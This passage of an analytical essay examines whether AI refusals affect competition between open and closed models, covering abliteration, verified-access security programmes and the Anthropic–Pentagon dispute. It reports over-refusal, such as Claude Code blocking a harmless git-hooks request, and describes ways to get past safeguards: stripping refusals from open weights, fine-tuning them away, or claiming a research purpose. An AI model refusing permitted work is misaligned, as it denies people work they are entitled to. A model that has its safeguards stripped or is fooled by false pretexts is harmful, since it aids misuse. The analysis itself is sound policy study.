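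Claims about millions of users deserve particular caution. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) has the headline "Millions Download Dangerous LLMs", but its summary refers to millions of downloads, which is not the same as millions of users. Orr co-founded Alice, a company that sells AI security, so he has a commercial interest in people taking the danger seriously. He also writes, plausibly, that the vast majority of people use AI through closed models and their official apps, but this doesn't tell us what users of open models do.

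None of the three repository studies measures the share of an open model's users who keep the official version. Even a high share would not refute the premise, which is only about people who want a model that does not refuse. Someone who keeps the official Qwen model may never have had a request refused, or may not have minded. A proper test would follow people who minded the refusals and count how many switched to a variant, how many put up with the refusals, and how many didn't know variants existed.

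Data from 10a Labs give indirect evidence about who uses uncensored models. In mid-2024, programmers published about 30 new applications a month that used these models. By late 2025, they were publishing between 140 and 188 a month. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, when Ollama was making existing variants easier to install and months before Heretic multiplied the number of variants. Of the 1,643 applications, 43 percent mention Ollama in their instructions, while only 14 percent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Thirty percent use Dolphin models, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to Dolphin's place in Ollama's library.

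10a Labs does not compare this growth with that of AI applications in general, so programmers may have been building more applications of every kind. If convenience did cause the growth, many people who would have liked an uncensored model had gone without one, even though variants were free.

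## Does removal settle the competitive question for open models?

Removing the refusals from most open models takes little money or effort, though many people who might want to apparently never do. According to the removability argument, an open developer's choice about refusals therefore hardly affects its competitive position. The existence of a workaround isn't enough to establish this. It means only that refusals burden a buyer no more than removing them would, and that burden may or may not be small enough to ignore.

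### The most that refusals can cost a buyer

Suppose a buyer does work worth V dollars a year with an open model, and refusals block a share f of it. If she keeps the official model, she loses fV. If she strips it, she pays C for the edit and loses a share a of the model's ability. Assume that her work loses value in the same proportion. She will choose whichever costs less, so the competitive penalty is

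min(fV, C + aV)

Suppose her work is worth $10,000 a year, the edits cost her $50 a year including her time, and an edited model is 2 percent less able. Removing refusals then costs her $250 a year, $50 for the edits and $200 in lost value. If refusals affect 5 percent of her work, they cost her $500, so she removes them and the penalty falls to $250. If they affect 1 percent, they cost her $100, so she keeps the unedited model. Being able to remove refusals therefore limits her penalty to $250 a year but doesn't eliminate it.

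She breaks even when f = a + C/V, or 2.5 percent here. Because the price of the edit is fixed, this threshold falls as the value of her work rises. It is 12 percent for a hobbyist whose work is worth $500 a year and barely above 2 percent for a company with $1 million of work. Lost ability is therefore almost the only concern for large buyers, and occasional users will rarely gain from an edit.

An edit that leaves some refusals is worth less. If a fifth remain, the buyer who was losing $500 still loses $100, which raises her total cost of stripping from $250 to $350.

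A rival can win the user over only if switching costs her less than the cap. Removability therefore protects an open developer from clearly inferior rivals, but not from close ones. Suppose another developer's model never refuses but is slightly worse at everything else, so that switching to it would cost her $300 a year. If she could not remove her current model's refusals, she would switch, because staying would cost $500. Since she can remove them for $250, she stays. She would still leave for a rival that cost her only $200.

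Many buyers never come near the cap. In the earlier example, refusals affected 0.2 percent of a firm's requests. They hardly matter to that firm because they are rare, and they would be just as rare if the developer had kept the weights closed. Removability matters to buyers like the security company, whose requests the model refuses every day.

### The developer, its official weights and the variants

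A buyer who swaps Alibaba's official Qwen model for a copy with its refusals removed is still using Qwen, writing software that works with it, and will probably try the next version. A count of Qwen's adoption should include her, even though Alibaba's official weights have lost a user. The table separates these effects.

| What the buyer does | The developer | Its official weights | Variants of its model |
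|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the official model | Keeps a user | Keep a user | No change |
| Moves to a stripped copy of it | Keeps a user but loses any fees she paid | Lose a user | Gain a user |
| Moves to another developer's model | Loses a user | Lose a user | No change |

Removing refusals can reduce a developer's income from fees. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, publishes its models' weights but also sells access to the models. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3. A customer who sends 100 million tokens a month and gets 20 million back pays $228. If she switches to a copy with its refusals removed on someone else's server, Z.ai loses that income, even though people use GLM as much as before. If she had been running the official weights on her own machine, Z.ai would lose nothing, because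 she wasn't paying it.

Variants with refusals removed can also harm developers that lose no customers to them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, warn that a single major misuse could turn public opinion against open models altogether. An attack that used a stripped model would then hurt every open developer, including those that trained their models most carefully.

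The selection argument depends on which dispositions become more common, and variants with refusals removed are at a disadvantage there because developers rarely build official releases from them. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, presumably starting from its own copy rather than one that a hobbyist had stripped of refusals. Each official release can therefore bring the refusals back, and someone has to remove them again. Selection among copies builds up from one generation to the next only if the developer notices that people prefer the stripped version and trains its next model to refuse less.

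### Users who keep the default

The cap helps only people who know that they can remove refusals. Suppose refusals cost each of 100 users $500 a year, and ten of them know how to remove them for $250. The average penalty is then $475, only slightly less than the $500 it would be if nobody could remove refusals. The download figures are poor evidence, but they suggest that most people who use open models use the official versions.

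A defender of the removability argument can reply that people keep the default model because refusals rarely bother them. This is probably true of most users, so their staying with the default doesn't show that refusals put the developer at a large disadvantage. But it can't be true of everyone. A user who is frustrated by refusals and has never heard of abliteration will probably try another app before she thinks of modifying the model. The developer then loses her to a rival, even though she could have downloaded a version with the refusals removed for free.

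### Users who depend on a host

Many people use open models through a company that runs the model for them, usually in its official version, so they can't edit it any more than they could edit a closed model. But if the licence permits it, any host can offer a version with refusals removed, without asking the developer. Customers can then move to that host and keep using the same family of models, which customers of a closed developer can't do.

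The price of the edit hardly matters to a host, which can spread it over all its customers, but the hardware rent matters more. At the $23,000 a month assumed earlier for hardware that can run Kimi K2, a host needs 100 customers who each pay $230 a month to cover the rent. A host that already runs the official version cannot simply replace it with the edited one, because some of its customers, like the bank with the chatbot, want the refusals.

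A customer's cap therefore depends on how many other people want the same model with its refusals removed. If enough customers want that version of GLM-5.3, a company such as Abliteration.ai will serve it, and getting it is as easy as changing suppliers. If only a few want such a version of a less popular model, each has to rent a machine or accept the refusals.

### What remains after the refusals are gone

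Removing a model's refusals may leave its developer's other choices in place, such as the bias about Taiwan that Ko found. If so, the model would still be less attractive to buyers who dislike those choices.

In a 2026 discussion under a post by Nina Panickssery, who co-wrote the paper on the refusal direction, a participant who favours obedient AI claimed that these costs are considerable. In this participant's view, training a model to have good values makes it worse at following ordinary, harmless instructions. It also makes it harder to get the model to adopt a particular user's tastes, moral outlook or writing style, even where the developer would have no strong objection.

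Suppose such habits cost the buyer in the example another 1 percent of her work, or $100. Removing the model's refusals would then leave her $350 worse off in total, and she would do better to move to the rival that costs her $300. Since she has the weights, she could also train the habits away, but she would first have to notice them and then write examples of what she wanted instead, which is more work than running Heretic.

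The claim about instruction-following is only an assertion, and the effect could go the other way. Many buyers presumably like a model that is honest with them. A developer of open models might even attract customers through values that survive abliteration, as long as customers who dislike the model's refusals can remove them.

### Open developers make different choices

If refusals didn't affect competition between open models, developers could train in as many or as few as they liked, and their choices do differ a great deal.

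Tech Against Terrorism, which works to stop terrorists from exploiting technology, ran a pilot test of 27 models in 2026, 23 of them open-weight. It graded nearly 2,500 responses to requests for help with 26 kinds of terrorist misuse. Each request was a single question with no follow-up, and gave a harmful purpose, a benign one such as research, or none. The models refused outright in 57 percent of cases. In another 15 percent, they objected but then supplied the content.

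The two safest models were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. A model from the Chinese company MiniMax was nearly as safe. So an open developer can release a model that refuses about as reliably as a leading closed one. But outsiders can then remove the refusals, as they had done to two other models in the pilot, which complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests. Each figure is probably based on only about 90 responses, but the gap between these two models and the others is far too large to be chance.

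In the pilot, Tech Against Terrorism also found that compliance rose from 17 to 42 percent when it changed only the stated purpose of a request, from causing harm to doing research. A legitimate researcher may therefore avoid many refusals by explaining her purpose, which is easier than editing the model. But anyone can claim to be a researcher, so the refusals are also less useful against people who lie.

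GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released before GLM-5.3, is at the permissive end. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* relays TechCrunch's account of a test by the safety nonprofit SaferAI. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology, which could serve either medicine or weapons. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not complete that part of the test.

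The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also assessed GLM-5.2, in July 2026. It found that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models, which suggests that they blocked some. This need not conflict with SaferAI's result, because the two organizations set different tasks. Either way, a buyer who wants this kind of help from GLM-5.2 would gain little from removing its refusals, because the official model already gives most of it.

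These differences do not settle whether refusals affect competition between open models. Developers could differ because buyers care so little about refusals that each developer can follow its own preferences, because some developers are courting buyers who dislike refusals, or because some spent less on safety training. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to find out whether open models that refuse less gain users faster than equally capable ones that refuse more.

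Z.ai was more careful with its next model, GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find such flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that its skill at exploiting them had grown more than Z.ai intended. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on hardened software, compared with 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2.

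The delay probably cost Z.ai little, because it was already selling access to GLM-5.3 through its own service, and the model was in effect closed for those two weeks. By September, Abliteration.ai was selling a version without the refusals, so any refusals that Z.ai had strengthened did not last long. But the security partners could use the two weeks to look for flaws in their own software before anyone else had the weights, and any flaw they fixed stays fixed even if later copies of the model refuse nothing.

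### Good values or obedience

The discussion under Panickssery's post was mainly about whether an AI should follow its principals' intent and accept their corrections or act on good values of its own. One thread turned to how much protection trained refusals give once people can download a model. The participant who favours obedience wanted the safeguards against catastrophic misuse placed around the model. The company running it could restrict who controls its standing instructions, and could also use a classifier, a separate program that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Another possibility was to remove dangerous abilities from the model.

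A critic replied that this would be difficult if open models close to the frontier handle a substantial share of all AI use, a share the critic guessed at more than 50 trillion tokens a day. Governments could require hosts to use classifiers, but people who run a model themselves could leave them out. The critic concluded that the values trained into an open model are its main safety property. Users can fine-tune refusals away, but the critic thought most don't bother.

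The defender of obedience asked which dangers those refusals would prevent, since highly motivated people could get past both refusals and classifiers. Lazy users would find an obedient model easier to misuse, but the defender considered this minor compared with the benefit of giving people with very different preferences an AI that serves them.

The critic agreed about highly motivated people but thought them rare, arguing that most people who want to do harm put little effort into it, including most who attempt mass killings. The critic compared refusals to a locked front door, which prevents a good deal of crime even though a determined burglar can climb through a window.

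By the end, the two disagreed more about priorities than about facts. The defender cared less about harms short of catastrophe. The critic was unsure how things would turn out. Classifiers at every host would make misuse harder, but good models may run on laptops within a couple of years, and people can easily share versions with the refusals removed. The critic kept to the narrower claim that trained refusals and added classifiers are not equivalent when the weights are public.

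The formula for the penalty supports that narrower claim. Someone who runs the weights herself can leave out a separate classifier at no cost and with no loss of ability, so C, a and the penalty are all zero. A developer that relies on such a classifier will lose none of these buyers over refusals, but the classifier won't restrain them either. Trained refusals offer a little more protection and impose a slightly larger penalty because they are harder to remove.

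Another commenter went further than the critic, arguing that society will have to restrict the spread of open models before they become truly dangerous, because anyone with the weights can remove good values as well as refusals. The claim about removing values is fair for fine-tuning but less clearly true of abliteration.

The discussion also covered whether refusals belong to value alignment. One participant argued that a model that obeys its developer's written policies shows intent alignment, because the developer is one of its principals. Someone replied that instructions work like values if they were fixed at the outset and nobody can later override them, unlike instructions that a principal can still revise.

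An open-weight model is hard to classify under this distinction. Its developer can no longer revise the refusals in copies that people have downloaded, but whoever holds a copy can. The refusals might as well be the model's own values to a user who never changes the weights, while someone who uses Heretic can treat them as a previous owner's instructions and remove them in about an hour.

### Moot for competition and moot for safety

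Refusals no longer matter for competition if the buyers whose work they block remove them. They can still matter for safety, because the people who would do serious harm are mostly a different group, with different skills and patience, and may not remove the refusals.

Suppose a security company removes the refusals from an open model, while a teenager who asks the official version how to hurt a classmate gets a refusal and drops the idea. In this case, the refusals do some good and lose the developer no customers. But if an office using a hosted version switches to a rival after a run of mistaken refusals, while a competent attacker runs a copy without refusals at home, the developer has lost a customer and still has not stopped the person it most wanted to stop.

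How much harm refusals prevent depends heavily on who would cause it. Suppose 1,000 people ask an open model for help with something harmful, and when it refuses, 950 give up and 50 find a variant that doesn't refuse. If all of them would do equal harm, refusals prevent 95 percent of it. If each of the 50 would do a hundred times as much harm as each of the others, refusals prevent about 16 percent. The critic and the defender could therefore agree on how many people give up and still disagree about whether the refusals were worth having.

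In *Why Don't We Put Handguns in the Convenience Aisle?*, Miessler (2026) wants the most popular open models, as well as ChatGPT and Claude, to decline requests for help with harming people. Handguns and fentanyl are available all over the world, but grocery shops do not stock them in the convenience aisle, because a little friction keeps some people from acting on an impulse. The argument can hold even if refusals are easy to remove, as long as people acting on impulse do not stop to remove them.

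*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) defines the "safety gap" as the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them, and reports that this gap widens as models get larger. Removing refusals from a large model may therefore help an attacker much more than removing them from a small one. As models grow, tests of the official version become a poorer guide to what a determined person can get from it.

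Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI considered how others might alter it for misuse. According to Özcan and colleagues, it delayed the release in July 2025 and fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, to find out what others might achieve. It concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models and published the weights. Hundreds of abliterated versions followed, as a developer should expect, but OpenAI had at least based its decision on a model altered for misuse.

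DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests. Such tests take time, and the removability argument doesn't address that delay, because a buyer can remove a model's refusals but can't get the model before its release. If an open developer spends two months testing while its rivals release models, its customers have two months to try those instead.

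## What buyers of closed models can and cannot change

Buyers of closed models never receive the weights, so the removability argument is right that they cannot strip out refusals themselves, as users of open models can. But the vendor can lift a restriction for one customer while keeping it for others. By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both ran standing programmes for such exceptions, and Anthropic had spent most of the year in a dispute with the US military over how far they should go.

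### The layers a vendor controls

That dispute produced an unusually detailed public description of a closed model's restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably. Safeguards outside the model monitor for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Customers also agree by contract to a usage policy that prohibits certain applications.

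Strictly speaking, only the training produces refusals, but a classifier can also block a task, and a customer who needs the answer doesn't care which layer blocked it. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security practitioner Helton (2026) describes how Anthropic's new guardrails blocked a harmless request in April 2026. Helton had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to look for interesting patterns in the configuration options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer takes an action such as saving a change.

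The usage policy does not block anything by itself. If a customer breaks it, the vendor has to notice and then act, for instance by closing the account. Vendors therefore add account rules, such as identity checks and record-keeping.

| Layer | Where it acts | What a customer can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the weights | Explain the purpose of a request; ask the vendor for a differently trained model |
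| Classifiers and monitoring | On the servers, around the model | Switch to a looser setting, once the vendor has approved it |
| Usage policy | In the contract | Negotiate, if the customer is important enough |
| Account rules | At sign-up and afterwards | Tighten them for its own staff, but not loosen them |

An ordinary customer's main tool is therefore an explanation, which made a large difference in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, though mostly with open-weight models.

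A more forceful method is to retrain the model through the vendor's fine-tuning service. In February 2025 the research organisation FAR.AI reported that paid fine-tuning services could weaken refusals in closed models, as Qi and colleagues had found in 2023. Since then OpenAI and Anthropic have begun loosening the safeguards themselves for customers they have checked. This gives honest customers less reason to fine-tune refusals away, though it doesn't stop dishonest ones from trying.

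### Verified access for security work

Both programmes cover computer security. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models.

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity automatically to reduce friction from safeguards, and a limited set of organisations got more permissive models. In April OpenAI added tiers and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak Access.

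Anthropic launched its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026 with a single level of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three tiers that replaced it on 6 October. In the table, penetration testing means attacking a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work for which the vendor relaxes its safeguards |
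|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking repairs |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Penetration testing, developing exploits |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Much the same as Daybreak Blue |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Much the same as Daybreak Red |
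| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids |

OpenAI requires individual applicants for Blue to be adults with a paid plan, to pass an identity check and to own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. Meeting these requirements does not guarantee approval, and neither does having a commercial contract.

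Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. An established testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with one good piece of evidence, such as a recent public credit for discovering a software flaw. A smaller firm without such evidence must have been registered for at least a year, advertise its testing services publicly, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates, and supply evidence such as a client reference from the past 12 months. The security company in the earlier examples would probably qualify, but a skilled and honest tester who started her own business last month would not, and would have to use Defense Access instead.

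Anthropic works with the US government to review every applicant for Specialized Access, so officials have some influence over which private companies get the fewest restrictions.

### What approval leaves in place

Approval removes only some of a closed model's restrictions. OpenAI warns that Daybreak does not remove all refusals, and Anthropic tells approved customers to expect some refusals and classifier blocks even on permitted work. In every tier, Anthropic still prohibits denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it fails), extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. The programme covers only computer security, so it doesn't help a biologist whose legitimate questions trigger a block.

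Anthropic also normally requires customers to let it retain their data, which a firm that handles its clients' secrets may dislike. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion, whereas nobody can take back an edited model that a user has already downloaded.

Neither company lets approved customers freely pass on their access. OpenAI bars them from using Daybreak in products for their own customers and points them to a separate partner programme. Anthropic accepts applications from firms whose staff use Claude and hand over finished work, and from makers of defensive products whose users cannot direct the model. It does not yet accept applications for products that let users write their own prompts, so a start-up can't use its programme to build and sell a security chatbot with fewer refusals.

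For a buyer who does qualify, the benefit can be estimated in the same way as the benefit of an edit. As before, V is the yearly value of the work and f the share that refusals block. Let q be the chance of approval, s the share of the blocked work that approval restores, and C the cost of applying. The expected gain in a year is

qsfV − C

Suppose the security company does $1 million of work a year with a closed model and refusals block 5 percent of it, or $50,000. If the application costs $2,000 in staff time, has an 80 percent chance of success and would restore 80 percent of the blocked work, the expected gain is 0.8 × 0.8 × $50,000 − $2,000 = $30,000. The formula has no term for lost ability because the vendor has prepared and presumably tested the model, which is an advantage over an abliterated copy. But the landlord who wants to mislead his tenant has no chance of success, because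 no vendor runs a verification programme for that.

### The same model under different safeguards

A vendor can offer fewer refusals by training a separate model. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it fine-tuned for security work. OpenAI built the successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, on the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* describes GPT-5.6-Cyber as "designed to reduce refusals" on some of the riskier tasks.

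OpenAI can also change the safeguards around a model without changing the model itself. Axios reported that OpenAI had delayed the release of its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. Ordinary customers and Blue customers get Astra with its standard safeguards, while Red customers can switch on reduced refusals for the same model. Programmers can choose the setting for each request. Because the restriction can change from one request to the next, it presumably lies at least partly outside the weights, although OpenAI could also be sending those requests to a differently trained copy.

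OpenAI gives Blue customers reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but they need Red to get them on its successors, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol. A defender with Blue access must therefore choose between a newer model and fewer refusals. OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue customers.

Anthropic appears to do something similar under two names, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. All three tiers of its programme include Mythos, and none lists Fable. The two share a usage allowance on some paid plans, and Anthropic published a joint safety report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. These facts would fit one underlying model with two sets of safeguards, but they don't establish that Fable and Mythos have the same weights.

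In April, as Helton noted, only organisations that Anthropic had picked could use Mythos. By early December, an independent researcher with a Pro subscription could apply for Defense Access and, once approved, pay for Mythos with usage credits.

### The defence department's dispute with Anthropic

Government agencies can bargain directly with a vendor, sometimes smoothly. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its own partners to make the model usable for the agency's work.

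The defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, already had far looser terms than ordinary customers. Since March 2025 it had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the monitoring in Claude Gov could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see its results. The usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but only by contract, because Anthropic could not see how the department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these limits. The dispute was therefore mainly about what the department had promised not to do, rather than what Claude would refuse.

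In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) gives a different reason for each. Anthropic considered current models too unreliable for such weapons, and considered such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. The objection to the weapons could lapse as models improve. In *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, the company's chief executive allowed that they "may prove critical for our national defense", and said that the department had not accepted an offer of joint research on reliability.

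The department held that the law should be the only limit on its use of a tool it had bought. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two limits would have restricted it little in practice, and it objected to a supplier's power to set them.

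Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, made a serious argument for that objection after the department lost in court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he points to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of an essential system reserves control over lawful military uses. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, claimed that Anthropic had told him officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. An officer in the middle of an operation could reasonably dislike that arrangement. However, the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

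On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or perhaps use a law to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with it. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter of designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the draft contract, saying "we are very close here". The next day, Amodei argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation could cover only the use of Claude in the department's own contracts.

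The department had made two designations under separate laws, and courts have ruled differently on them. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She added that the department was free to choose another vendor. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

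*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the two judges in the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. They also cited occasions when the model had reportedly refused government tasks, even though Anthropic had since resolved the problem. Government vendors may conclude that even a refusal they quickly fix can count against them later.

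On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation was still in force then.

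Michael had not softened his position either. In a 20 November interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". He described broader restrictions than the two limits in the court record, and Amodei had listed operational planning among the uses Anthropic supported.

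### What the dispute cost

Hegseth's case against Anthropic included the selection argument's third premise, that buyers can switch. He told the company that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI, a rival, announced its own deal with the department on the day of the ban. Every other vendor was under pressure too, because Hegseth had ordered in a January memorandum that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". The forum post *When the Court Said Orwellian* quotes the memorandum as requiring models "free from usage policy constraints".

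But the switch was slow. The government allowed six months for it, and the military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. Hegseth had praised the model's "exquisite capabilities". A buyer that depends on a good model will put up with unwelcome terms for a while, even after deciding to leave.

The penalty was also larger than a lost sale. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million, but the company puts its lost business in the billions. Most of the difference presumably comes from the designation's effect on contractors and other customers. A bank that dislikes a vendor's terms can switch vendors, but it can't tell thousands of other companies to do the same. The case is therefore poor evidence of what happens in an ordinary market to a vendor that sets limits.

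Anthropic survived the loss comfortably. It listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, a record for a stock market debut, though it might have raised more without the dispute. A vendor with that much other business can evidently afford to keep a limit that one very large customer rejects.

### Competition over exceptions

The fourth premise needs a qualification. Buyers of closed models cannot remove constraints without the vendor's consent, but vendors often give it. Competition then affects vendors' policies and their rules about who qualifies for an exception, as well as how often the standard model refuses.

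The events of 2026 look like competition of this kind. OpenAI opened its programme in February and Anthropic followed in April. OpenAI expanded its programme in April and again in August, and Anthropic introduced its three tiers in October. Anthropic also relaxed a condition that had kept out some privacy-conscious buyers. In April its application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations whose data Anthropic did not retain, but by December those with an exemption could join.

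Rivalry may be only part of the reason vendors make exceptions. As models became better at hacking, vendors tightened their standard safeguards and blocked more legitimate work, so they would have needed exceptions even without a competitor. They have also made some of the conditions for access stricter. OpenAI gave its existing individual users until 1 October to obtain a security key, and Anthropic scheduled stricter sign-in requirements for Defense Access to start on 15 December.

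Exceptions weaken the selection argument because they let a vendor treat buyers differently. OpenAI can keep Astra's standard refusals for the general public while making exceptions for penetration testers who would otherwise leave. Competition would then reward vendors that are good at telling buyers apart, and the standard model could keep refusing.

This works only for buyers whom a vendor can recognise and wants to serve. The newly established tester, the start-up with the security chatbot and the biologist all have legitimate reasons to want fewer refusals, but neither security programme gives them what they need. They can wait for the rules to change, put up with the refusals, or look for a model elsewhere.

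## When refused buyers turn to open models

Buyers who cannot get an exception from a closed vendor can take the refused work to an open model, so closed vendors may also be competing with open models over refusals. The start-up that doesn't qualify for Anthropic's programme could build its security chatbot on GLM-5.3, and the closed vendors would lose its business to Z.ai. How much business they can lose depends on how well open models do the refused work, and on whether buyers move the rest of their work too.

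### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months. They find the earliest closed model that scored as well as the best open one and compare the release dates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did this using an index that combines many tests, and found that the leading open models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026. *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch AI's findings, gives a gap of about three months for October 2025.

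Most of the documented cases of refused buyers come from computer security, so the gap between open and closed models in that field matters more here. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws, and longer attacks on simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On one of the longer attacks, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before it. AISI considers the result on the longer attack weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks, and they lack the active defenders of a real one.

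CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 that month and found its general ability similar to that of GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and its cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

| Source | Ability | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Leading open models | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
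| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, long attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The newest estimate is one of the largest, but it doesn't establish that the gap is growing, because Epoch and AISI use different tests. AISI measured a cyber gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

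AISI and CAISI also jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks and could not complete the hardest exploits. It helped with offensive work without refusing.

GLM-5.3 did better in figures that seem to come from Z.ai's own tests. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models beat it on ExploitBench, which requires exploiting the flaws. A buyer who only wants to find flaws may therefore give up less by switching than one who needs working exploits.

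When closed models are improving quickly, an open model can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind on one general index, because it matched GPT-5.4's score of 51. But by then Claude Fable 5 had a score of 60.

The tests may also be misleading. *How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones may understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that some of the difference could come from hosting companies running open models badly. Interconnects, a newsletter that often covers open models, objects that CAISI and Epoch test coding with a simple standard set-up. Developers train their models to work inside richer programs such as Claude Code, and buyers use those programs.

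### How many refusals it takes to lose a buyer

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a closed model succeeds at 80 percent of the tasks it accepts, while an open model accepts every task and succeeds at 60 percent. Let r be the share of tasks that the closed model refuses. A buyer who can use only one model gets more done with the open one if

0.8 × (1 − r) < 0.6
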